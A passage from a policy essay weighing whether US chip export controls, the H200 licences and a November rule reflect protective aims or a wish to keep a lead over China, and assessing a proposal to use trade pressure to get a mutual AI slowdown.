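| Developers at home | No limits | No limits | Some limits on releasing models, none on pace | Limits on both sides if there is a deal |
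| Price | Firm at first; exceptions for sale from 2025 | A 25% payment | No payment; diplomacy caused delay | A mutual slowdown |
| End | None stated | None stated | None stated | The deal |
| Sharing | None | Chips, but no safety work | Talks, but few results | Probably some verification |

The 2022 controls went well beyond chips for training AI. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), they were also meant to limit China's ability to produce certain chips and chipmaking equipment. They covered equipment for making advanced memory chips, which go into phones as well as data centres. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to using computing power as a measure of danger at all, because how people use a system is what makes it a weapon. A program that steers a drone may need little computing power, and a very large model may only translate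 text. *The LLM Mirage* proposes regulating systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects instead.

The cruder method makes sense because an inspector can count chips but can't see what a customer will do with them next year. A company also needs a great many chips to train a model that could escape its control, so a threshold on computing power suits that danger better than it suits the danger from drones.

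The exemption for recommender systems in the November rule is a good sign of right intention. They earn Chinese companies a lot of money but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so a state that only wanted to hold back Chinese business would have had little reason to exempt them. The same rule removed the control on model weights, which is odd for a state that fears dangerous models. But the government had never enforced that control, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights.

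**Developers at home.** None of the three measures made an American company develop AI more slowly. But *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that by July 2026 American officials were using export controls to decide which American models companies could release to everyone and which only to approved users. These limits on American companies are some evidence that officials took the danger seriously. The evidence is weaker because one reason for the policy was a suspicion that people in China would use the models to attack American infrastructure, so a state that wanted only to stay ahead of China might adopt it too.

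A difference in legal powers may explain much of the double standard. BIS can restrict an export by issuing a rule, while limiting how fast American companies train their models would probably require an act of Congress. This excuse is weaker if the president opposes such an act, and Trump has opposed a slowdown.

**Price.** The H200 licences do worst here. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Bauerle Danzman (2026) reports in *A Strategy of Extraction* that Trump first asked for 20%. By December the share was 25%, this time for the H200, a much better chip. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls this a "pay-to-play scheme". If a chip could help to cause a catastrophe, a quarter of its price would not make up for that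 risk.

But officials might have decided that the chips were safe enough to sell, and then decided to charge for them. In that case the payment would be like a duty collected on inspected cargo, not a bribe. Haggling over the percentage doesn't rule this out, since people also haggle over harmless goods. The order of the decisions would be better evidence. If officials reviewed the security risks first, and refused some chips regardless of payment, the payment probably wasn't why they approved the others.

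A state can also lift a restriction in exchange for diplomatic favours. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported in July that the administration was easing its approach to controls as it looked for leverage in trade talks. The H200 decision doesn't fit that explanation well. Trump had reached a truce with Xi six weeks earlier without offering the chips, and the Carnegie Endowment could not identify anything he had got in return for them.

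The November rule involved no payment, but other interests affected its timing. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes it as a move to calm public anger over the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China without antagonising Beijing too much. Scandals often prompt governments to do things they should have done already, so this is weak evidence about the aims of the officials who wrote the rule. The months of delay are stronger evidence about the president, who was willing to leave the loophole open while he improved relations with Xi.

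The United States has not said what China could do to have any of the three measures lifted. A state that wants to keep its lead would prefer this silence, but a cautious state might also stay silent, because nobody knows which safety methods will work on future models, and a government that named a condition now might have to honour it when the danger was greater. Governments don't announce an end date for controls on plutonium either. But under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country that gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections can get help with civilian nuclear power, while a Chinese AI company can't get chips on similar terms.

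When the November rule came out, Bessent was about to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The Los Angeles Times reported that earlier talks had produced few tangible results. Those who oppose sharing safety work and verification with China usually argue that China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, maintains that Beijing wants international controls on AI because it expects American companies to obey them and intends to make sure Chinese companies do not.

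If a rival state would cheat on an AI agreement, that is a good reason not to rely on its promises. It is also a reason to want inspections, which would reveal the cheating, so it can't excuse a state that refuses to negotiate about them. The Center for American Progress thinks the talks need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. A government might still reasonably keep some safety research secret, because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful to an army.

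These five results are not all independent evidence. Distrust of China could explain both why the United States has named no condition for lifting the controls and why it shares so little, so those two results should not both count at full weight. The H200 payment is harder to attribute to distrust, because a state that distrusted China would have been less willing to sell. On the whole, the licences look least like a protective measure, and the November rule looks mixed. The 2022 controls are the hardest to judge, because an administration that feared Chinese weapons would have written much the same rule as one that wanted the United States to remain the strongest military power.

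### Threatening trade to get a mutual slowdown

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States use economic pressure to obtain something that protects both countries. One strength of the proposal is that it demands a slowdown from China, which is the protective aim itself. It would also bind American companies. On the requirement view, it has the further merit of forcing the United States to choose between its aims. If China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, the United States must at some point accept less than a permanent lead or give up the deal. A government that insisted on both the deal and a permanent lead would show that the lead mattered more to it than protection.

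The proposal looks worst on scope. If the United States throttled ordinary trade, it would hurt Chinese workers and American shoppers who have nothing to do with AI. Defenders of the proposal could say that a threat works only if carrying it out would hurt, and that a successful threat never has to be carried out. But some threats fail, so whether this one is proportionate depends on what the United States would do after a refusal.

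There are two serious reasons to doubt that a threat would make China limit its AI development. First, the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is far less likely to accept such limits than it was to agree about nuclear decisions. It notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both sides, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. Second, a threat could provoke retaliation. When China responded to Trump's 2025 tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, Trump backed down.

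Goldstein and Salib's premise partly answers the first doubt, since a deal that did not keep China in second place would require less of China than Amodei's plan does. The reply to the second doubt is weaker, because a threat works only if the other side believes both that it will be carried out after a refusal and that it won't be carried out after an agreement. Within about twenty months, the United States banned the H20 chip, permitted its sale for a share of the revenue, licensed a better chip and then tightened its rules on remote access. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the pressure would stop once they had slowed down. The United States could reassure them by writing the condition for ending the pressure into law, or by slowing its own companies first for a limited period.

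A proposal also has an unfair advantage over actual policies in this comparison, because nobody has lobbied for exceptions to it yet. The 2022 controls would have passed the test of price for almost three years, until the administration began taking a share of the sales.
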